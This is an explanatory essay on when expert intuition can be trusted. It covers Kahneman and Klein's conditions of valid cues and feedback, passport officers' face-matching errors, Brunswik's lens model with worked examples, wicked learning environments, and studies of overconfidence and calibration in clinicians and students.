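### Skill in one task and none in the next

Kahneman and Klein think that in most professions, people have real skill in some tasks and none in others, which they call fractionated expertise. Their example is an auditor who is good with "hard" data, such as the money a company's customers owe it, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A likely reason is that auditors eventually learn whether the customers paid, but may never hear of a fraud they missed. Weather forecasters are similarly better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail.

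Klein and Kahneman worry about different forms of this problem. Klein worries about people who meet an unfamiliar case in their usual job, such as a doctor faced with a disease they have never seen. Kahneman worries about people who use knowledge gained in one task to do another. For example, a therapist who knows a patient well and can tell how today's session is going might also feel able to say how the patient will be in five years.

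Experience can produce good judgment in one task but not in another that looks almost identical. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company's shares are worth. The analyst can do this well with a fairly simple rule, which is to multiply the company's earnings by the market's current ratio of share price to earnings. But the same analyst still can't reliably predict whether the price will rise or fall from there.

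Competition can hide skill when all the competitors are skilled. In American football, the scouts who assess college players for professional teams would judge them far better than novices would, and the players they rate more highly do tend to have better careers. But every team employs good scouts, so no team reliably chooses better than the rest. Comparing the teams' results therefore doesn't reveal how skilled the scouts are.

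### Passport officers and faces

Some jobs give people plenty of practice at a task without teaching them to do it well. Passport officers routinely compare faces with photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 of them at their own desks in the Sydney passport office. Students posing as applicants came to each desk with a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, and a photo appeared on a laptop for ten seconds. About half the time, the photo was of someone else.

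The officers accepted 14% of the false photos and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The test was easier than real life in some ways, because the genuine photos were only a few days old and each false one showed the closest lookalike from a small group of students. A real fraudster could search much more widely for a match, or change their appearance to fit the photo.

This first test had no comparison group, but later ones did. The researchers showed 84 pairs of photos to 27 officers and 38 students. Together, the two groups recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person, but correctly rejected 89% of those that didn't. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. They did better only at matching a new photo to an official ID photo of the same person. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general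 public.

The officers had an average of eight and a half years in the job, and some had more than 20, but length of service made no difference to accuracy in any of the tests. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. Accuracy varied widely between officers. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommended hiring people who are already good at the task.

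They suggested that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. An officer who accepts a false photo will usually hear nothing more about it. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by giving some officers feedback and others none. Feedback has produced modest gains in other face-matching research, though *You shall not pass* (2020) found that it helped only in some circumstances. Officers also have few chances to learn from fakes, which are much rarer at a real counter than in the experiment. The 2021 paper *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare.

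Practice with newer tools hasn't produced good judgment either. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) tested passport officers who checked about 60 computer-generated lists of possible face matches a day at work. They did no better than untrained students and made errors on about half the lists in the test.

Other people can do this task considerably better. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), students scored 46% on a test modelled on the same passport work. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations and court cases, scored 69%. Seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76%. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (October 2026) attributes the examiners' skill to rigorous training and professional experience as well as natural ability. So the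 photos contain enough information for people to do much better, and it seems some kinds of experience can teach them to use it.

### Poor minds or poor environments?

Naturalistic researchers argue that nobody could do well at many of the tasks in the studies comparing clinicians with formulas, so the results are better evidence of poor environments than of poor judgment by the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein, who make this argument jointly, note that the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians, and that none of these studies caught clinicians overlooking a highly reliable cue that the formula had used. When cues are weak, a formula has the advantage because it can pick up slight regularities and apply them consistently.

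Goldberg's figures partly support the view that the environment limits experts' accuracy. Even the best weighted sum of the MMPI scores reached an accuracy of only 0.46, so no psychologist using a rule of that kind could have done very well. The weather forecasters also support this view, since they had good cues and did about as well as a formula. But the environment doesn't explain why so many psychologists did worse than a formula that imitated them. Both had the same weak cues, and the psychologists lost accuracy in how they used those cues.

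The reply also depends on people finding good cues when they exist. Kahneman and Klein think people normally will, given enough experience and rapid feedback that doesn't mislead them. Baseball, which they mention themselves, is an awkward case for this view. Scouts and managers had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they often neglected important statistics and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Larrick and Feiler add that teams overvalued speed, compared with patience and power at bat, until people began to analyse the records systematically. The cues had been available all along, so unpredictability does not explain the failure. Slow feedback could be part of the explanation, because a scout may wait years to see how a young player turns out.

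An organisation can sometimes decide who should make a judgment without settling this argument. Few borrowers default on personal loans, so bad risks are hard to pick out, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas. Kahneman and Klein agree that this was right. Decisions became faster, cheaper and less influenced by the applicant's race or sex.

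## What conditions make an intuition trustworthy?

In their 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment contains valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. If either condition is missing, experience can fail to produce good judgment.

The paper began with an invitation from Kahneman, who recalled in a 2022 lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, that he had asked Klein to help him find the boundary between marvellous intuitions and flawed ones. Colleagues in both camps objected, which he thought strange. Kahneman disliked what he called "angry science", the usual exchange of critiques and replies in which each side attacks the other's weakest argument. He preferred adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them.

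Kahneman remembered the work on his paper with Klein taking six or seven years. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein says it took about six, starting in 2004. Klein once arrived at Kahneman's apartment believing they had nearly finished, but Kahneman said he was feeling mischievous and asked for major changes. Kahneman also pushed for the subtitle, *A Failure to Disagree*, which Klein calls "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time".

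Kahneman and Klein ran no experiments together, although most of Kahneman's other adversarial collaborations had involved joint experiments. They argued about existing research until they found a position both could accept. Their conditions are therefore a synthesis of earlier findings and have not been confirmed by a test designed for them. Kahneman and Klein claimed little originality and credited Shanteau, Hogarth and others with anticipating many of their conclusions.

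### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. For a nurse to sense correctly that a baby is ill, the baby must show some sign of illness, and the nurse's memory must link that sign to illness. Without both, they argue, a correct intuition could only be luck.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" defines validity as a stable relationship between cues and later events, whether or not anyone has identified the cues. It rates medicine and firefighting as fairly high in validity.

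An adequate chance to learn means prolonged practice with fast, clear feedback. The amount of practice depends on the task. A child can learn to recognise a dog without seeing thousands of examples, but a common estimate for becoming a chess master is 10,000 hours of practice. Larrick and Feiler point out that some players have become grandmasters in only 3,000 hours, and that the practice has to be demanding. For example, decades of driving around a city don't prepare someone for a motor race. Fire commanders can extend their experience by imagining fires and discussing them with colleagues. Talent matters too, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

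An environment can have valid cues that a particular person has had no chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The laws of physics still connect the fire to the collapse, but the firefighters have never encountered such a building. The passport officers had a similar problem with faces because they rarely heard about their mistakes. By contrast, a share trader has years of practice and gets a clear result every day, but can learn almost nothing from them.

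The paper gives two conditions, validity and the opportunity to learn. Kahneman gave three in his lecture, presumably because he counted practice and feedback separately.

### Uncertain but valid

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein classify poker as highly valid because skill reliably improves a player's chances, even though the best player in the world loses many hands.

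Suppose a bet on a hand of cards costs £10 and pays £30 if it wins. A player who makes 100 of these bets, each with a 40% chance of winning, spends £1,000 and can expect to collect £1,200. With a 30% chance, the player can expect to collect only £900. Someone who can tell the better hands from the worse ones, and bets only on the better ones, will make money in the long run despite losing about six in ten of those bets.

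Uncertainty makes learning slower. Losing a hand of poker doesn't show that the bet was a mistake, so a player needs many hands to find out which habits work. Kahneman and Klein also describe warfare as an environment that is both valid and uncertain, but a general may fight only a few battles in a career, while a keen poker player can play thousands of hands in a year. Warfare may have valid cues and still give generals too little practice to learn them.

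Share prices are also unpredictable because a public cue to a price stops working once traders act on it, whereas the odds of drawing an ace stay the same however many players know them. Larrick and Feiler describe the result as a random walk, in which price changes follow no predictable pattern. Kahneman and Klein say that predicting individual shares is a zero-validity task "to a good approximation". The qualification is necessary because the argument covers only public information, so someone who knows a company's secrets or finds a new cue before other traders do might still predict a share's price.

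### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid in its earliest stages. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. The patients then developed typhoid because he did not wash his hands and was infecting them himself. The medical writer Lewis Thomas, who told the story, called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", a New York cook who had spread the disease without feeling ill.

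Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, where feedback is missing or misleading and experience teaches the wrong lessons. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) contrasts it with a kind environment, where feedback is plentiful and accurate. The story is an anecdote, and the physician's diagnoses can no longer be checked. But it shows that the usual summary of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which requires "rapid and unequivocal" feedback, is incomplete. The physician's feedback was unequivocal, since the patients he expected to fall ill did so. Kahneman and Klein discuss wicked environments elsewhere in their paper, and their conditions work only if feedback must also be accurate. The physician could have discovered his mistake only by making some predictions without touching the patients.

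Feedback can also be misleading because it is incomplete. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who try to learn how much stock to order. Suppose a shop stocks 50 coats a month, and over four months customers want 40, 50, 60 and 70, an average of 55. The shop can sell only 50 a month, so it sells 40, 50, 50 and 50, an average of 47.5. A manager who learns from sales will underestimate demand, and experiments have found that people do this even after training in how supply chains work. Similarly, emergency doctors see how a patient responds in the first few hours but often don't see what happens later, and by then other treatments have affected the result.

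### Where the two authors still differed

In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should never act on a gut feeling without checking it. Kahneman, the sceptic, answered that people who have to decide quickly must follow their intuition, though he would not take it at face value. The fire commanders Klein studied follow their intuition under time pressure but still check it before acting.

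Kahneman and Klein disagreed more sharply about unusual problems. Kahneman trusted surgeons who had performed the same operation many times, but was warier than Klein of intuitions about nearly unique problems. Klein agreed that big business decisions, such as entering a new market or buying another company, were not made in high-validity environments. But he thought these decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then imagine how each option might go wrong. Kahneman worried that an executive could feel sure of a new product without considering that a rival might be ahead.

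Klein and Kahneman also disagreed about when checklists are most useful. Klein wanted pilots to use them before take-off, but thought them less useful in complex and ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether an item applies. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in uncertain situations, because a list can restrain overconfidence even if it can't prevent every error. For example, he would have a board ask whether several reports in favour of a deal all came from the same source.

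Kahneman wanted people to postpone intuition until they had gathered the evidence. Someone who prices a company too early will give that number too much weight later. Klein feared that methods for avoiding errors could also suppress insights, and thought that quick first impressions helped people see which information mattered.

These differences mostly concern the many cases between firefighting and stock picking, where cues are informative but weak. The conditions do not settle how much to trust an intuition in those cases, so Kahneman and Klein each relied on his own inclination. In 2011 Kahneman still described Klein as "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", while noting that Klein disliked the word "bias".

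### The lens model

Psychologists had a way to measure these conditions long before Kahneman and Klein wrote about them. Egon Brunswik, developing an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, compared cues to a lens through which a person views something that is not directly visible. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe an early application to experts, which Kenneth Hammond reported in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists had estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between the psychologists' estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

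That figure shows how accurate the psychologists were, but not what limited them. The lens model equation, which researchers worked out in the 1960s, separates the possible causes:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

To use the lens model equation, a researcher finds the weights on the cues that best predict the outcomes, then the weights that best reproduce the person's judgments. Every term except the square roots is a correlation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, the working paper behind their 2008 meta-analysis, averaged the terms over 259 task environments from 78 papers.

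| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Accuracy: how closely the judgments follow the outcomes | 0.55 |
| *R*ₑ | Predictability: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ | Consistency: how closely the judgments follow the person's own weighted sum | 0.80 |
| *G* | Matching: how closely the two weighted sums agree | 0.81 |
| *C* | How closely the parts that the two sums fail to capture agree | 0.05 |

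The equation comes from splitting both the outcome and the judgment into a part that the cues predict and a part left over. *G* is the correlation between the two predicted parts, and *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ give their sizes. *C* is the correlation between the two leftover parts, and the square roots give their sizes. The best-fitting weights capture everything that a weighted sum of the cues can, so the predicted part of the outcome is uncorrelated with the leftover part of the judgment, and vice versa, which is why the equation has no other terms.

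The term containing *C* is the *N* of Goldberg's psychologists, and it also covers the use of valid cues missing from the researcher's list. This term is usually small. If *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both 0.8, each square root is 0.6, so even a *C* of 0.17 adds only about 0.06 to accuracy.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions fit the equation fairly well. *R*ₑ measures how well the cues on the researcher's list predict the outcome, and when it is low, no weighted sum of those cues can predict the outcome well. *G* and *R*ₛ measure how well the person has learned which cues matter and how to use them consistently.

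### When the meaning of the cues changes

Imagine a fruit buyer who predicts how sweet peaches will be from their redness and scent. The two cues are uncorrelated, and both are standardised, which means measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sweetness is on the same kind of scale. Redness has a true weight of 0.8 and scent a true weight of 0.4, so

*R*ₑ = √(0.8² + 0.4²) = √0.80 ≈ 0.894

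The buyer has learned to give redness twice as much weight as scent, which is exactly right, so *G* is 1. The buyer is very consistent, with an *R*ₛ of 0.95. Because the buyer uses no other information, *C* is 0. Accuracy is therefore 1 × 0.894 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

Then the growers switch to a variety that turns red whether or not it is ripe. Redness now has a weight of 0, but the weight of scent rises to 0.894, so sweetness is as predictable as before. The buyer applies the old rule as consistently as ever, but its correlation with the best rule is now only 0.4 ÷ 0.894, or about 0.447. The buyer's accuracy falls to 0.447 × 0.894 × 0.95, or about 0.38.

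A second buyer, equally consistent, never learned that redness mattered more and has always given the two cues equal weight.

| Buyer | *G* before | Accuracy before | *G* after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights redness twice as much as scent | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Weights both equally | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The more skilled buyer was slightly better before the change but much worse after it. Equal weights are still not a safe choice in general. If scent had lost its value and redness had risen to 0.894, the skilled buyer would have scored 0.76 and the other buyer still 0.60. Fine-tuned judgment loses the most accuracy when the cue the expert relied on most loses its value.

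Accuracy can even become negative. If redness kept its weight of 0.8 but came to indicate sour fruit, the skilled buyer's accuracy would be −0.51, and the opposite of the buyer's judgment would be a better guide than the judgment itself. A nurse who moves from adult to newborn care faces a similar problem when cues have the opposite meaning in newborns.

Both cues might instead lose half their strength but keep their relative importance. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, *R*ₑ is about 0.447 and the skilled buyer's accuracy is about 0.42. This is nearly as low as with the new variety, where redness was no longer informative. The buyer could get back to 0.85 in that case by relearning the weights. When both cues have weakened, the buyer already has the right weights, and only better cues would help.

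Meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore makes an expert's intuition trustworthy only while the relationships the expert learned still hold. After the growers switched varieties, the buyer still had long experience, and the cues as a group were as informative as before. An outsider who checked only for a predictable environment and a long history of good feedback would have approved the buyer's judgment when it was failing.

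In one sense Kahneman and Klein allowed for this, because their definition of validity requires stable relationships. But they say little about how an expert would learn that a relationship had ended. They say real experts can often recognise when a case fits no familiar category, but that ability would not obviously help the fruit buyer, because a red peach of the new variety looks like any other red peach. They also warn that changing conditions can make an algorithm obsolete, but set no matching requirement for people.

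### Can anyone apply the conditions in advance?

If the only evidence that an environment is valid is that experts do well in it, then validity can't explain why they do well. Kahneman and Klein come close to this circularity when they infer from experts' consistent failure to beat novices that long-term political events are unpredictable. Tetlock's later finding that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons shows why that inference is risky.

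Success is also poor evidence of skill when many people make predictions. If 1,000 people each toss a coin every year to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall, about 31 of them will be right five years in a row.

Kahneman and Klein's argument about share prices avoids the problem, because it depends on how markets work and would hold even if nobody had ever tested a stock picker. The lens model also avoids it, because researchers calculate *R*ₑ from cues and outcomes, without using expert judgments. Goldberg's figure of 0.46 for psychiatric diagnosis, for example, came from patients' test scores and their actual diagnoses.

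This method's weakness is that someone has to list the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average *C* of 0.17 in studies of experts and 0.03 in studies of novices. *C* was also higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves than when researchers supplied them. One explanation is that people were using information the researchers had left out. If so, *R*ₑ understates how predictable the environment is. A high *R*ₑ, confirmed on new cases, shows that valid cues exist, but a low one may only mean that nobody has listed the right cues. Before researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses, a formula built from textbook signs of infection would have missed some of the cues the nurses used.

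Kahneman and Klein also set no threshold for "sufficiently high validity". Without one, they accepted the same conditions in their interview but still disagreed about how much an executive's intuition was worth in the same kind of business decision. The conditions are most useful when validity is very high or very low. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 43 tasks and 1,032 people, found average accuracy ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the cues or the people explain the difference.

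Some of Karelaia and Hogarth's evidence about how people learn fits the conditions badly. Across all their studies, predictability had almost no correlation with either matching or consistency. People in noisy environments learned the weights about as well as people in predictable ones, and were less accurate only because the cues were weaker. In field studies, though, people were more consistent when the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. Low validity seems to limit accuracy without always preventing learning, although there is nothing to learn when validity is zero.

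They found no evidence that people improved when told how their judgments had turned out, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcomes did help. This counts against an account that relies so heavily on feedback, but doesn't refute it. The learners had about 100 attempts on average, while a nurse may see thousands of patients. The studies also differed in their tasks and in how well people did at the start. Earlier research suggests that knowing the outcomes helps when a task has only about two cues, and helps much less when the task is complex and uncertain.

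These results support Larrick and Feiler's addition to the conditions, which is that people can learn cues from their profession as well as from their own successes and failures. A profession can pool its experience, test it and teach the results. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, and then practise under supervision. A doctor can therefore develop sound intuitions about a disease whose outcomes are slow to appear, if others have followed enough patients. But a whole profession can also learn the wrong lesson or keep an outdated one. Doctors bled their patients for centuries. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks widely used a formula for estimating how likely investments were to fail together, and it left out how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell.

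Hogarth and colleagues later revised the idea of a wicked environment by distinguishing the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person uses what they have learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random variation, and wicked if they differ systematically. One of their examples is a personnel manager who has learned how well a test predicts success at work. The local university then lowers its admission standards, so the strongest candidates no longer apply, but the manager doesn't know this. The original feedback was sound, but it came from a different group of applicants.

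This version explicitly requires past and present conditions to match, a requirement that Kahneman and Klein leave mostly implicit. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly consider environments that keep changing, but suggest that these are usually wicked and can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. They also think that people tend to assume a match by default, because this is easy and it is often unclear how to correct for a mismatch. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that people learn much of what they know without noticing the conditions in which they learn it, which makes it harder to compare those conditions with later ones.

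Still, comparing the two settings can be faster than waiting for judgments to fail. The personnel manager might need a year to see that the new recruits were disappointing, but could find out about the lower admission standards by calling the university.

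## Can experts tell from the inside when an intuition is sound?

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman helped pick candidates for officer training. In one test, eight soldiers who had never met had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. If the log touched the ground or the wall, or any of the men touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. Kahneman (2011) recalls in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* that they felt the stress revealed each man's true nature. They were ready to declare that one soldier would never make it and another would be a star.

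Every few months, Kahneman and his colleagues compared their assessments of cadets with the opinions of commanders at the officer school, and found that their predictions were little better than blind guesses. This depressed them for a while, but when the next group arrived for assessment, they felt they could see each man's character as clearly as before. Knowing the statistics didn't change how they rated new candidates and hardly reduced their confidence. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity because it reminded him of a visual illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows it is false.

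Kahneman wrote this account more than 50 years later, and it includes no measurements of how confident he and his colleague were. The feedback also covered only the soldiers they had let into the school, so they may have been better at spotting hopeless candidates than the results suggest. But neither point explains why they felt so sure about each new candidate when they believed their predictions were nearly worthless.

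Kahneman later saw something similar at a firm that managed money for wealthy clients. The firm gave him eight years of results for about 25 advisers, which it used to set their bonuses. If some advisers were more skilled than others, those who ranked high in one year should have tended to rank high in other years. Kahneman compared the rankings for all 28 pairs of years and found an average correlation of 0.01. When he told the executives and then the advisers, nobody disputed the figures or seemed troubled by them. He thought the advisers' own experience of making careful judgments was far more convincing to them than a statistic.

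### Why weak evidence can feel convincing

According to Kahneman, confidence is a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. The evaluators at the wall had watched the men for an hour in an artificial situation, where a man might have taken the lead because he happened to be standing in the right place. But everything they saw of him fitted together, and they had no way to allow for what they had not seen.

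Kahneman and Klein trace the point about coherence partly to a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Pieces of evidence often agree because they repeat the same information, and then their agreement adds little. Suppose two interviewers rate job applicants, and each interviewer's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how well people later do the job. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of *c* with each other, the accuracy of their average is

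0.5 × √(2 ÷ (1 + *c*))

If the interviewers notice different things, *c* might be 0. They will then agree on whether an applicant is above average only about half the time, but the accuracy of their average rating will be 0.71. If they notice nearly the same things, *c* might be 0.9. They will then agree about 86% of the time, but the accuracy of their average rating will be only 0.51. The second pair would probably feel much surer of their choices, even though they would be wrong more often.

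Dale Griffin and Tversky added in 1992 that people pay more attention to how strongly evidence favours a conclusion than to how reliable it is. Doctors also seem to respond to the amount of evidence. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, describes research in which clinicians became more confident when they received extra information about a patient that was no use for the diagnosis.

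People are also more confident in answers that come to mind easily. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, describes an experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people some answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. Those answers then came to mind faster, and people were more confident in them. Trusting a quick answer is usually sensible, since people tend to answer faster when they are right, but they also trust quick answers that are wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat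 less selective universities.

### The applicants an employer never sees

Experience can create false confidence as well as correct it. Einhorn and Hogarth argued in 1978, and summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), that people often act on a judgment in a way that hides some of the evidence against it. An employer, for example, does not learn how rejected applicants would have done.

Two hypothetical employers each hire 50 of 100 applicants. The first has no ability to judge people, but the job is easy, and 80 of the applicants would succeed at it. The second is a fairly good judge, but the job is hard, and only 20 would succeed.

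| | Hired, succeeded | Hired, failed | Rejected, would have succeeded | Rejected, would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, easy job | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Some skill, hard job | 15 | 35 | 5 | 45 |

Each employer sees only the first two columns. Of the first employer's 50 hires, 40 succeeded, so this employer will probably feel like an excellent judge of people, although hiring the other 50 applicants would have worked just as well. Only 15 of the second employer's 50 hires succeeded, so this employer may feel like a poor judge, although those hired were three times as likely to succeed as those rejected. If both learn only from what they see, the first employer will end up more confident despite being the worse judge.

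The employer's own actions can make the record look better still. If the first employer's training prevents half of the failures that would otherwise occur among the new staff, 45 of the 50 will succeed. An employer with some skill will also see fewer failures by hiring only the few most promising applicants. Einhorn and Hogarth built a mathematical model that combined these factors with the quality of the judgment itself. They found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgments under a wide range of conditions.

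Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. Like the physician who spread typhoid, he may be causing what he predicts. He could test his judgment by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him money.

But selective feedback can't be the whole explanation. Kahneman and his colleague regularly heard how their cadets were doing, and the advisers' firm had eight years of results, yet they all remained confident. People may also ignore help that would expose the weakness of their judgment. In three experiments reported in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a potential juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a formula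 that was right 77% of the time but seldom did, and they were less accurate than the formula and highly overconfident.

### Confidence in the popular answer

In 1975 the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of English opposites, such as "beautiful" and "ugly", with their translations in languages they did not know. They were right 58% of the time, slightly more often than chance. They also had some idea of which guesses were right. Their accuracy rose from 54% when they said they were guessing wildly to 66% when they were most confident.

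It was hard to see how anyone could judge their own guesses about Yoruba. The next year, Koriat repeated the experiment with many words that most people were likely to translate wrongly. For those words, people were more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence seemed to depend on whether they had chosen the answer most people found appealing, which had usually been correct in the first experiment.

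In a 2008 study, Koriat tested this idea by giving 41 University of Haifa students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. He deliberately included some misleading questions. The students chose an answer to each question and rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Koriat then grouped the questions by whether at least 28 students had chosen the same answer, a majority too large to attribute to chance.

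| Questions | Number | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | −0.24 |

On the 13 questions that most students got wrong, students were 69% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. They also tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Students who knew more overall showed the same pattern as those who knew less.

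Part of the gap between 69% and 23% comes from the scale, which started at 50%, so a student who admitted to guessing every time would still have seemed overconfident by 27 points. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that psychologists have paid too little attention to such effects when they report overconfidence on hard questions. Koriat himself notes that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when researchers choose a representative set of questions instead of selecting misleading ones.

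Neither objection explains the negative correlation, because that correlation comes from comparing each student's right and wrong answers to the same misleading questions. But the effect was small. When Koriat matched the two kinds of question for the size of the majority, students were about 16 points more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one when the popular answer was right, and only about five points more confident when it was wrong.

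To explain the pattern, Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people think of several considerations and feel confident if most of them favour the same answer. Because people draw on much the same considerations, an answer that one person's considerations clearly favour will be the one most other people choose. The 2008 study had already found that students chose popular answers faster, whether or not they were right. Koriat (2011) found the same link between confidence and popularity in judgments about what people saw. In 2026 Koriat extended this work to people's sense that they know something they can't recall and their predictions of how well they will remember what they are studying.

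These experiments did not test experts at work. But if Koriat is right, experts who share the same training can all confidently make the same mistake. Fruit buyers who had learned that red peaches are sweet would judge a new variety quickly and confidently, even if its colour no longer indicated sweetness. A buyer who asked a colleague for a second opinion would probably get the same answer.

### Forecasters and physicians

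Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person who gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right will be right about 70 times. But even perfect calibration doesn't mean that someone can tell a good intuition from a bad one. A doctor who diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and is always 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to decide which diagnoses to check. To do that, the doctor must feel more confident when right than when wrong, which researchers call discrimination.

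The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports some evidence that forecasters at the US National Weather Service, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. By contrast, Lee Ross and his colleagues found that people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15% when they predicted their own and other people's behaviour. The textbook notes that the forecasters, bridge players and oddsmakers all get regular feedback. Forecasters also avoid the employer's problem, because they can see whether it rained after every forecast, and the forecast doesn't affect the rain. But all three groups are also unusual in thinking about odds all the time, which could be part of the reason they are less overconfident.

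Physicians have a more mixed record. Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 33 examined calibration. Confidence often failed to match accuracy, with some studies finding overconfidence and others underconfidence. On hard cases, doctors may become less accurate without becoming much less confident. In one study by the psychologist Ashley Meyer and her colleagues, physicians got only about 5% of the very difficult cases right, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article that quotes her.

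Experience did not reliably improve calibration, though some studies found that experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. Feedback during training can help, and so can asking doctors explicitly to consider other diagnoses. Just asking them to reflect does not seem to help. Most of the studies used written descriptions of patients, because researchers often can't establish the correct diagnosis for real patients. Doctors might behave differently on a ward. In one study, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

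Most of this research looked at calibration rather than whether doctors know which of their decisions are right. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*. They gave 52 French physicians written descriptions of 60 patients with headaches and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the patients did, because they had at least one "red flag", such as a stiff neck or a headache that came on suddenly. The physicians also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

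They were right 79% of the time, but their average confidence was 87.5%. All but six of the 52 were overconfident. They were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Patient | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 89% | 84% |
| Not urgent | 88% | 82% |

When the physicians sent an urgent patient home, they were still 84% confident on average. They were slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case than when they raised a false alarm, though a miss is usually more dangerous. Lakhlifi and colleagues calculated how well the physicians' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, compared with how well it could have done given their skill at telling urgent cases from the rest. The physicians scored about 0.6, where 1 would mean that they had made full use of that skill in judging their own decisions.

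The physicians were also about as confident in hard cases as in easy ones. Only 58% made the right decision in the typical case with one red flag, compared with 87% or 88% when there were no red flags or several. Senior doctors judged themselves no better than junior ones, although the study was too small to rule out a difference.

At the end, the physicians estimated how many of the 60 patients they had got right. It is unclear whether their estimates were too high or too low. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that the estimates were about ten points too low on average, but the same paper gives the typical estimate as 83%, which is above the physicians' actual accuracy. If the estimates were too low, the physicians were overconfident about each decision but not about their overall record, which would fit Kahneman's experience in the army.

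### What Klein and Kahneman agreed on

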